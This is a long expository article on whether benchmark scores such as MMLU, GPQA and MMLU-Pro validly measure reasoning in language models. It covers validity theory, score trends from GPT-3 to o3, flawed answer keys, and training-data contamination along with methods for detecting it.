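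Such tests fail to meet the condition of measurement invariance, which requires that a person and a model with the same level of reasoning ability have the same chance of getting each question right. Formally, *F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ), where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers *X*, ξ is the level of the trait and *g* is the group to which the test-taker belongs. A model that remembers a question from its training data breaks this condition, because it will answer correctly more often than a person who reasons equally well.

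Correlations with other benchmarks don't solve the problem. Sühr and colleagues imagine "IntelliBench", a new test of machine intelligence whose makers show that models that score well on existing intelligence benchmarks also score well on theirs. If the existing benchmarks reflect something else, such as the amount of computation used in training, the correlation suggests that IntelliBench reflects it too.

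The argument still allows narrower uses of human exams, such as giving a model the bar exam to find out whether it can answer bar-exam questions. It applies when someone concludes that the model would practise law as well as a person with the same score. Sühr and colleagues would accept a human test if someone first validated it on models, so their objection is less absolute than that of Raji and colleagues.

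### How much validation benchmark makers do

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues shows how often researchers attempt such validation. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 and three from 2020. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. The 29 experts checked those by hand and kept 445. They then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it.

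Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition of their subject. About 35% compared their benchmark with others for a similar ability, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Twelve percent of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, and another 27% relied partly on such data. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

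These percentages are approximate. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement between the two readers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages for plain facts, such as whether a paper reports error bars, are probably more reliable than those for judgements, such as whether a definition is contested.

*The Benchmark Trap* relies on this review to conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless. The figures don't quite support that, since a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never checked. The reviewers are more hopeful. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues say that methods have not kept up with changes in what benchmarks are meant to measure. A decade ago, benchmarks measured things like accuracy in recognising handwritten digits, and now they are supposed to measure "reasoning"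 and "harmlessness".

One of the review's eight recommendations applies directly to MMLU. If a benchmark requires knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. For the question about the heated tank, an evaluator could first ask the model to state the gas law. A wrong answer to the question would then show a problem applying the law if the model could state it, but might only reflect a missing fact if it couldn't.

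### Three accounts of validity

What counts as evidence that a test is valid depends on how validity is defined. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a causal account of validity, in which a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid in this sense because changes in temperature change the reading. To validate a reasoning benchmark this way, researchers would have to find a reasoning ability inside the model and show that it produces the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for now. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow behaviours such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.

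The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same GSM8K score could be valid evidence about school arithmetic and poor evidence about logic. The account avoids any dispute over what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it gives little help in defining reasoning and mixes the question of what a test measures with the ethics of using it.

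Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a network of relations to other abilities and to observable results. To test for reasoning, researchers would first write down this network. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The tasks under reasoning include continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, judging syllogisms, and planning.

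Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task, check it against an independent test of the same task, and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. Finally, they would compare that score with scores for other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, the reasoning score should correlate with working memory, which is closely tied to reasoning in people, but not with emotional intelligence.

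If the results contradict the network, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning yet have very poor working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature. But under that rule, if a model really did reason well despite a poor working memory, its results would be treated as evidence of a faulty test.

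Scores on existing benchmarks correlate almost as strongly across subject areas as within them, so a reasoning benchmark will probably correlate with nearly everything, including abilities that the theory of human abilities treats as separate. If so, few current benchmarks could qualify as tests of reasoning in particular. Abilities may also be less separate in models than in people, in which case the theory's network of relations between abilities needs to change.

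Freiesleben starts with a theory of human reasoning because people will understand the word in its human sense, however a paper defines it. Sühr and colleagues would rather define new traits that distinguish models from one another. That would avoid false comparisons but leave the original question about reasoning unanswered.

### Broader claims need more evidence

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim and ask what evidence it requires. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook is a much smaller step than inferring that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Researchers can check the first claim directly by giving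 the model the textbook problems, but expert reasoning is a construct, so they can only measure it indirectly.

The framework distinguishes five kinds of validity:

- **Content:** the items cover everything the claim is about.
- **Criterion:** the scores predict a known outcome, or agree with a test that people already have reason to trust.
- **Construct:** the test captures the whole ability and nothing else.
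- **External:** the result holds in other settings and formats.
- **Consequential:** the effects of interpreting and using the score fit its purpose.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to three claims people base on GPQA scores. The narrowest claim is that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA measures this directly, so the main issues are whether the questions cover those subjects and whether the result holds for other question sets. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which is good evidence that the questions require specialised knowledge.

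The claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general is broader and requires criterion validity, such as a correlation with real graduate exams, which the GPQA paper does not report. The broadest claim is that the model has a general reasoning ability, and it requires all five kinds of validity. The GPQA paper reports no comparison with other tests of reasoning, and it is unclear how much of a score comes from reasoning and how much from knowledge or memory. Non-experts could search the web, which was an attempt to separate reasoning from knowledge or memory, but a time limit may have held them back in a way that doesn't affect a model.

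This approach can support some useful claims without a theory of reasoning. If Olympiad scores reliably predict linear algebra scores, a teacher can use them to make that prediction even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" means. But the prediction may fail for a new kind of model, and without a theory it is hard to know when.

### From 86% on MMLU to good general reasoning

Kane's method divides an inference into steps, and Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks. They write an inference as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that the measurement *M* supports the inference *I* only together with the assumptions *A*. The inference "This model scored 86% on MMLU, so it reasons well in general" has the following steps.

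| Step | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 86% is a fair record of how the model did on these items | A checked answer key and similar results under other scoring rules |
| Generalisation | The model would get about 86% on new items of the same kind | Unseen items from the same kinds of source |
| Extrapolation | It does comparably well on other tasks that need reasoning | Results on varied, unfamiliar and open-ended tasks, and a theory of what reasoning includes |
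| Use | People can rely on it for work that needs reasoning | Trials in that work, including the cost of errors |

The scoring step is the easiest to defend. The model chose the listed answer to about 12,100 of the 14,079 questions, which corresponds to being able to answer about 81% of them by the guessing formula given earlier. Some of MMLU's listed answers are wrong, and the choice of prompt and scoring rule can change a result by several points, but neither problem would turn a poor score into a good one.

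Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for generalisation: the test items are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population of items, and there are enough of them. MMLU easily meets the last condition, since with 14,079 items the standard error of a score of 86% is about 0.3 percentage points.

The other two conditions are doubtful. MMLU has been public since 2020, so models may have trained on its questions. Students also gathered the questions from free online sources, and nobody defined the population they were sampling. ImageNet shows why this matters. When researchers built a new test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same. The cause seems to have been small differences in how the two sets of images were collected, rather than years of tuning to the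 original test set.

Extrapolation is the weakest step in the inference. ImageNet results suggest that models' rankings carry over to other tasks better than their score levels do. Sixteen models kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks, but scores often dropped sharply after small changes to the images. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but are cautious about using it to infer error rates elsewhere. The claim that a model reasons well is about its level of ability, so it is less secure than a claim about ranking. Even rankings may be less stable for language models, because according to Sühr and colleagues they hold up only among models trained on the same data.

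Good results on other benchmarks would help but would not be enough to show that MMLU measures reasoning. Few MMLU questions isolate deduction or planning. Anyone who calls the score a measure of reasoning has to explain what reasoning includes, show that the questions represent it, and rule out knowledge as the main source of the differences between models.

The final step depends on the user. A hospital that picks the model with the highest MMLU score is using a decision rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that such rules should reflect the real costs and benefits, be fair to different groups, and have no harmful side effects compared with the alternatives. MMLU counts a wrong answer about a drug the same as a wrong answer about a treaty. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. Models had already passed the bar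 exam, but the exam doesn't require candidates to find real precedents. *Line Goes Up?* cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work, most of whom doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

Doubts about each step add up. Someone who is 90% confident in each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% confident that all of them hold (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of any one breaks the connection.

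### Do human exams meet these standards?

A defender of benchmarks can reply that human exams rarely meet this standard either. Universities admit students and employers hire people using scores that nobody has validated step by step. Some critics concede this. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that decades of work on human cognition have shown that these conditions are easier to state than to meet, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that psychologists are still improving the validity of intelligence tests after more than a century.

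The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands complete proof before drawing any conclusion from a score. It is less convincing as a defence of treating models and people alike, because human exams can rely on what examiners already know about people. A medical student who passes a written exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation, remember what a patient said ten minutes ago and notice that someone is in pain, so the exam doesn't need to test these things. New doctors also work under supervision, so the written score is never the only evidence. A model can have one ability without the others that normally accompany it in people, so a good exam result is much weaker evidence of abilities the exam didn't test.

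Some of the evidence is also easier to collect for models than for people. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of abilities, but researchers can run one model on hundreds of benchmarks. They can change a single detail of a question and ask it again without the first attempt affecting the second answer. With open models, they can also give every model the same extra training before a test, which removes some of the differences in preparation. The difficulty of validating human exams therefore does not justify skipping these checks for models.

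How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept fairly light evidence for a claim about reasoning in a puzzle game, but would require strict testing and independent replication for a claim about reasoning in deciding which patients need treatment first.

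## What the rise in MMLU scores from GPT-3 to o1 consists of

Between 2020 and 2024, the MMLU score of OpenAI's best model rose from 43.9% to about 92%. Nearly nine-tenths of that rise came before the first reasoning model. Most of the rise probably reflects wider knowledge, although better calculation also contributed and became more important at the highest scores.

### The published scores

Hendrycks and colleagues measured GPT-3's score using the original procedure described earlier. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 67.6% for DeepMind's Chinchilla, higher than the 63.4% that expert forecasters had expected by June 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Both models were given five examples and chose a letter, so their scores are roughly comparable with GPT-3's. The GPT-4 score is for the base model, before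 OpenAI trained it to be an assistant.

OpenAI has published three MMLU scores for o1. When OpenAI (2024) announced o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, it reported 92.3% for o1 and 90.8% for o1-preview, the early version it released that day. The main o1 announcement swaps these two numbers, apparently by mistake. *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public table of results, lists o1-preview at 90.8% and the released o1 at 91.8%. The calculations below use 91.8%.

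The same table lists o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model, at 92.9%. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the table in July 2025. In 2026, Phan and colleagues wrote only that current models score above 90%.

| Model | Score reported | How it took the test | Score | Corrected for guessing | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Five examples, letter only | 43.9% | 25% | 56.1% |
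| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Five examples, letter only | 70.0% | 60% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Five examples, letter only | 86.4% | 82% | 13.6% |
| o1 | 2024 | No examples, chain of thought | 91.8% | 89% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 2025 | No examples, chain of thought | 92.9% | 91% | 7.1% |

GPT-4 and o1 were tested with different methods, because o1 wrote out its working and GPT-4 did not. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same models. Writing out the working, known as chain of thought, raised GPT-4o's MMLU score from 87.2% to 88.7% and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 86.7% to 86.5%. The change of method therefore probably explains no more than a point or two of the 5.4-point rise from GPT-4 to o1.

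The wording of the prompt can matter more than that. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, MMLU scores typically varied by four or five points, and by as much as 11. Changing the order of the options can also shift scores. These effects are much smaller than the 42.5-point gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and o1.

### Points, errors and chance

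Rearranging the earlier formula gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75, where *s* is the score and *k* is the share of questions a model could answer without guessing. This share is about 82% for GPT-4 and 25% for GPT-3. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the raw score roughly doubled, while *k* more than tripled.

Progress seems to slow when measured in points. The gain was 26.1 points from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, 16.4 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 5.4 from GPT-4 to o1. Over the same steps, the number of wrong answers fell by 47%, 55% and 40%, which looks much steadier. The correction for guessing doesn't change these percentages, because it multiplies every error rate by 4/3.

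Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who asks a model 100 questions of this kind will see about five fewer mistakes with o1 than with GPT-4, while someone who has to find and fix the mistakes will have 40% less work.

By the formula given earlier, the sampling error for the whole test is only 0.42 points for GPT-3, 0.23 for o1 and 0.22 for o3. If the o1 and o3 results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.23² + 0.22²), or about 0.32 points. The actual difference of 1.1 points is more than three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

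Scores on single subjects are less precise than the overall score, because many subjects have only about 100 questions. At a score of 90%, the standard error is then 3 points for one model and 4.2 points for the difference between two. A five-point lead in college chemistry could easily be luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends ways to report this uncertainty. Such error bars don't account for faults in the questions.

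### The ceiling set by wrong answer keys

A model with perfect knowledge would not score 100% on MMLU, because some of the listed answers are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions in this re-annotated set, called MMLU-Redux, contained an error. The set gives every subject equal weight, although some subjects have more questions than others in MMLU. After adjusting for this, the team estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole test.

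The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. The experts found them in 57% of the virology questions, 26% of those on logical fallacies and more than 20% of those in college chemistry. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. For one question, the answer marked as correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and a copying error turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

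Logical fallacies and formal logic, two of the subjects closest to pure reasoning, have error rates above 10%. In one logic question, (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* is marked right and *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* is marked wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

The highest possible score depends on how often a perfect test-taker would still match the answer key on the flawed questions. If that share is *g*, the expected maximum is 93.5% + 6.5% × *g*. This is 93.5% if the test-taker never matches a flawed key, 95.1% if it does so a quarter of the time, as in blind guessing, and 96.8% if it does so half the time. The last figure is plausible because a badly worded question may still have an obvious intended answer.

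If GPT-4 and o1 both matched a quarter of the flawed answer keys, about 4.9 percentage points of each model's error rate would come from those keys. That would leave 8.7 points of real mistakes for GPT-4 and 3.3 for o1, a fall of about 62%, compared with 40% in the raw figures. Flawed keys can therefore make progress near the top of the scale look smaller than it was.

Flawed questions also make small leads hard to interpret. The gap between o1 and o3 amounts to about 155 questions, and MMLU has roughly 900 flawed ones. o3's lead may reflect greater knowledge, or it may come from matching more of the incorrect answer keys.

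Gema and colleagues noticed that models did at least as well on the flawed questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the answer keys. That is a reasonable suspicion for formal logic, but there is a more innocent explanation for law. The law questions are based on American law without stating it, so a model that applies American law will often match the key.

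Removing flawed questions can change scores substantially. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on those without flaws. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. This change in rank is less impressive than it seems, because the original ranking covered many more models and only 43 questions remained, each worth more than two percentage points.

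### Answer format and calculation

A higher score could come from following the answer format better, knowing more facts, or working through more steps correctly. Format explains only a small part of the rise, because the scoring rule for GPT-3 took its answer only from the letters A to D, so the model could not lose marks by writing something else.

Training models to answer questions did help. UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% in the original MMLU tests, five points more than GPT-3, despite having about a sixteenth as many parameters. But the best-known form of such training, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to have added little for GPT-4. OpenAI found that the base model and the assistant did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice questions from human exams.

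GPT-3 had much more room to improve at calculation. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or technical fields that emphasise mathematics. It could spell out the usual order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It scored 47.4% on college medicine but only 29.9% on elementary mathematics.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested where models benefit from chain of thought, or writing out their reasoning before answering. They ran 14 models on 20 datasets with and without chain of thought, then sorted the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign. On the others, direct answers were almost as accurate.

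An equals sign is a crude marker, but other results fit the same pattern. Subjects such as business also gained, and many of their questions turned out to involve arithmetic. Sprague and colleagues also reviewed 110 earlier papers, in which chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but an average of only 0.7 elsewhere. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025), which used a language model to extract results from the literature, also found the clearest gains in mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

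In further experiments, Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for each problem, such as a short Python program for a sum. The model then either answered immediately, worked through the plan in words, or passed it to a program that ran it. The plan alone produced little of the improvement, working through it produced much more, and running it as a program usually worked best. These results suggest that a chain of thought helps mainly by letting the model carry out a calculation and keep track of the intermediate results.

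The remaining MMLU questions may still require reasoning. A model can do some processing before it writes its first word, and chain of thought also barely helped on commonsense and reading questions that people would say require reasoning. In addition, all 14 models were only prompted to write out steps, and none had o1's training.

Better calculation could explain only part of the rise because of the mix of subjects in MMLU. Wang and colleagues' grouping places 2,552 of the 13,937 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering or computer science. Even if GPT-3 had guessed blindly on all of these and o1 had answered every one correctly, they would account for less than 14 of the 48 points gained. Questions in business and economics would add something, but most of the rise must have come from subjects where calculation is rare.

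### Knowledge and the reasoning models

Overall MMLU scores can rise from one model to another while scores in some subjects fall. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher, a much larger DeepMind model, and passed 90% in sociology, international law, US foreign policy, and high-school government and politics. But it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios, which include some of the subjects that depend most on working through steps.

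o1 improved on a broader front. It beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects, which would practically never happen by chance if the two were equally good. OpenAI illustrated only seven of the subjects, so the count says little about where the gains were largest.

On GPQA-Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, o1 raised the score from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, single-attempt accuracy rose from 9.3% to 74.4%. The same change of model added only about three or four points on MMLU.

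Smaller reasoning models help separate knowledge from calculation, because they have strong training in mathematics and science but store fewer facts. The figures below come from *simple-evals*. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions, and some of the MATH scores are from a 500-question version.

| Model | Reasoning model? | MMLU | SimpleQA | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | No | 86.7% | 24.2% | 49.3% | 73.4% |
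| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 88.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 90.8% | 62.5% | 69.5% | 87.1% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 85.2% | 7.6% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Yes | 86.9% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 97.9% |
| o1 | Yes | 91.8% | 42.6% | 75.7% | 96.4% |

o1-mini is better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science but scores 3.5 points lower on MMLU. OpenAI attributes this to its lack of broad world knowledge, and the SimpleQA scores support that explanation. GPT-4.5 came within a point of o1 on MMLU without being a reasoning model at all, and it knew far more facts than any other model in the table.

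Training a model to reason still improves its MMLU score somewhat, and the best evidence in the table is the comparison between o1 and GPT-4o. They did about equally well on SimpleQA, which suggests that they knew a similar number of facts, but o1 made 27% fewer mistakes on MMLU. It scored 3.1 points higher than GPT-4o on MMLU, far less than its 22.6-point lead on GPQA.

### Why researchers built MMLU-Pro

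By 2024, MMLU no longer separated the best models. In the year after GPT-4's release, its main rivals scored 86% or 87%. GPT-4o then improved by more than ten points on MATH but only about one on MMLU. Researchers use the term "saturation" for this bunching of scores near the top. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU as increasingly too easy for leading models.

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to be harder than MMLU and to require more reasoning. They first gave MMLU to eight small models and discarded every question that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 5,886 of the 13,937 questions, including 60% of those in business and 57% of those in history, but only 16% of those in mathematics. Models far weaker than GPT-4 could evidently answer much of MMLU.

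The team then added college-level science and mathematics problems and used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong answers, so that most questions had ten options. Experts checked the results, partly with the help of another model. The finished test has 12,032 questions.

GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, 16 points below its MMLU score, and other models' scores fell by as much as 33 points. Fewer lucky guesses explain little of GPT-4o's drop. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a score *s* corrected for guessing is (*s* − 0.1)/0.9. GPT-4o's corrected scores are 70% on MMLU-Pro and 85% on MMLU, which still leaves a gap of about 15 points. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about one or two points on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro. Changing the prompt typically moved MMLU-Pro scores by about two points, half as much as on MMLU.

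MMLU-Pro and MMLU differed most in the effect of chain of thought. It raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro and by 1.5 on MMLU. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 15.3 points on MMLU-Pro but lowered it by 0.2 on MMLU. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that MMLU-Pro requires more complex reasoning.

The extra reasoning that MMLU-Pro demands is mostly calculation. Sprague and colleagues found that the gain from step-by-step reasoning on MMLU-Pro also came mainly from questions with an equals sign. About 93% of the engineering questions are new problems from a science website, and many of them require long derivations, while the law, history and philosophy questions all come from MMLU. Answering MMLU-Pro questions still takes knowledge too. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to arithmetic.

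Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* has since made a harder version of MMLU-Pro by adding even more wrong options.

### What the rise shows about reasoning

The increase from GPT-3 to o1 is much too large to be the result of chance, prompting or bad answer keys. The later models can answer a far wider range of exam questions, including many that require calculation. But the overall score is weak evidence of reasoning in particular, because wider knowledge can make up for poorer reasoning, and better reasoning for gaps in knowledge.

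Two models can get nearly the same MMLU score and still differ widely in reasoning and factual knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.7% and o3-mini 86.9%, but o3-mini was 28 points ahead on GPQA and 24 on MATH, while GPT-4 Turbo answered nearly twice as many of the factual questions.

Some of the rise may also come from models having seen the questions before. Researchers have tested for this with new versions of MMLU, such as MMLU-CF.

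## How much of the score comes from having seen the questions

MMLU's questions and answers have been public since 2020, and developers train language models on text from the internet, so a model's training data may include test items or close copies of them. This overlap, called contamination, can raise a score without making the model more knowledgeable or better at reasoning. The evidence suggests that it adds a few points to some models' MMLU scores, far too little to explain the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On some other benchmarks, the effect is large enough to put the ranking of current models in doubt.

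### Copies, rewordings and similar questions

The simplest kind of contamination is an exact copy. If a web page gives the question about the heated tank followed by "Answer: C", a model trained to predict that page learns to follow the question with C. Some copies leave out the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes two MMLU questions found in the training data of Meta's Llama models. One page had the question and answer almost word for word, while the other had the question without its options or answer. A model could memorise the answer from the first page but could only become familiar with the question from the second.

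A reworded or translated copy puts the same question in different words, for example "Gas in a closed steel vessel goes from 300 K to 600 K. How does its pressure change?" Training on this version helps a model answer the original if the model treats the two as the same question, which language models do well. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) groups rewordings and translations with exact copies, because keeping the test private would have prevented all three.

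Similar questions, such as other exercises on the gas law with different numbers, don't count as contamination. They can still raise a score, because a model may learn the physics from them or pick up habits that only work on that type of question. OpenAI has said it mixed practice problems from GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4's scores on those two tests are hard to compare with those of a model that had no such practice.

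Angulo and colleagues point out that even a private test gives incomplete protection if its makers wrote the questions from published sources that the model has read. This matters little if MMLU tests what models learn from reading, but it is a problem for anyone who takes a right answer as evidence of reasoning.

### What exposure does to a score

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained small models on the MMLU test. They had a stronger model reword each question until it no longer shared a long run of text with the original. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, scored 54.8% on MMLU at first. After 16 passes through the reworded questions and options, it scored 85.9% on the originals, about the same as GPT-4. Training on a Chinese translation of the test instead raised its score to 80.9%,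 and training on the exact test questions raised it to 100%.

A high MMLU score can therefore come almost entirely from memory, even when a search for matching text finds nothing. But these models were trained on the whole test 16 times. In ordinary training, a test question is a tiny part of the text and may appear only once or twice.

Seeing a question often affects a model's score much less than memorising it does. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks with four options each. The correct option depended on an invented fact that a model could not work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their answers to the same task. This design rules out the possibility that the exposed questions were easier.

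Models trained without the relevant fact scored about 25%, the same as random guessing. Including the fact 64 times in the training data raised accuracy by only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and rewording the tasks hardly changed the gain. Singh ran the models with the extra training at less than half strength, so other settings would give different results. Still, the exposed models got most of the questions wrong, so the number of questions a model has seen can be much larger than the number it has memorized.

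Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied a wider category called semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model how to solve a test item, regardless of wording. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, covering 1% of its initial training text and all of its later training data. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces.

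They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark that requires reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had left out. It did not rise on a related test based on detective stories, but that comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing there. When only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, the rate the team estimates for real training data, accuracy on the left-out items still rose by 10 to 11 points. This was a simulation, because the search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's own data.

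Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improves at one benchmark's type of question but not at the wider ability. A new test in the same style would not reveal the problem, because the model would do better on the new questions too.

### Searching the training data

The oldest way to detect contamination is to look for text that appears in both the benchmark and the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI flagged any test item that shared 13 consecutive words with GPT-3's training text. OpenAI had meant to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left many in and retraining would have cost too much, so it compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on the unflagged items.

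The search flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing those items barely changed most scores. Many flags were false alarms. In three reading tests, over 90% of the items were flagged because their passages were in the training data, but the matches that OpenAI inspected did not include the questions and answers. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, GPT-3 scored three points lower on the unflagged items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged items may just have been easier. OpenAI acknowledged that the unflagged items may differ in difficulty from the rest.

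MMLU did not exist yet, but developers later ran similar checks on it. OpenAI took 1,000 MMLU questions, searched GPT-4's initial training data for three random 50-character strings from each, and estimated that the data contained about 0.6% of the test. Meta's analysis of Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). The two companies defined contamination differently, so the figures don't show that Llama 2's training data contained more of the test than GPT-4's.

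Text matching misses test questions that have been reworded in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found, and no filter removed more than 6.5% of them. On multiple-choice tests, text matching can also flag different questions as duplicates. Yang and colleagues cite two different algebra questions that match because both have the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. They propose finding the training passages closest in meaning to each test item and asking a strong model whether any of them is the same question.

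Outsiders can rarely do either, because most developers keep their training data private. Using only public tools, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated. The rate was 66.7% in philosophy, but the sample averaged only nine questions per subject, so that figure may represent six flagged questions out of nine.

### Testing the model instead

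Researchers who can't see a model's training data can delete one of a question's wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. The exact wording of a wrong option usually can't be worked out from the rest of the question, so a correct guess suggests that the model has seen the question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, which included the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, found that some models could reproduce all the original options when given only the text of an MMLU question.

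Some missing options are easy to guess without having seen the question. If the other options are that the pressure in the tank halves, stays the same or doubles, a model might guess "It quadruples." The method also misses a model that has memorized the right answer but not the wrong ones, or that learned from a reworded copy. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes two related methods. One gives the model the benchmark's name and the start of an item, then checks whether it completes the rest. The other checks whether the model gives a fairly high probability to even the least predictable words in an item.

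*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a model was trained on them. If the order in the published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not tend to give that order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may do so, because it learned to predict each question from the ones before. If the model had not seen the file, there would be a 1 in 100 chance of it giving the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles. The full method divides the benchmark into blocks and makes the comparison in each, which can give much stronger evidence.

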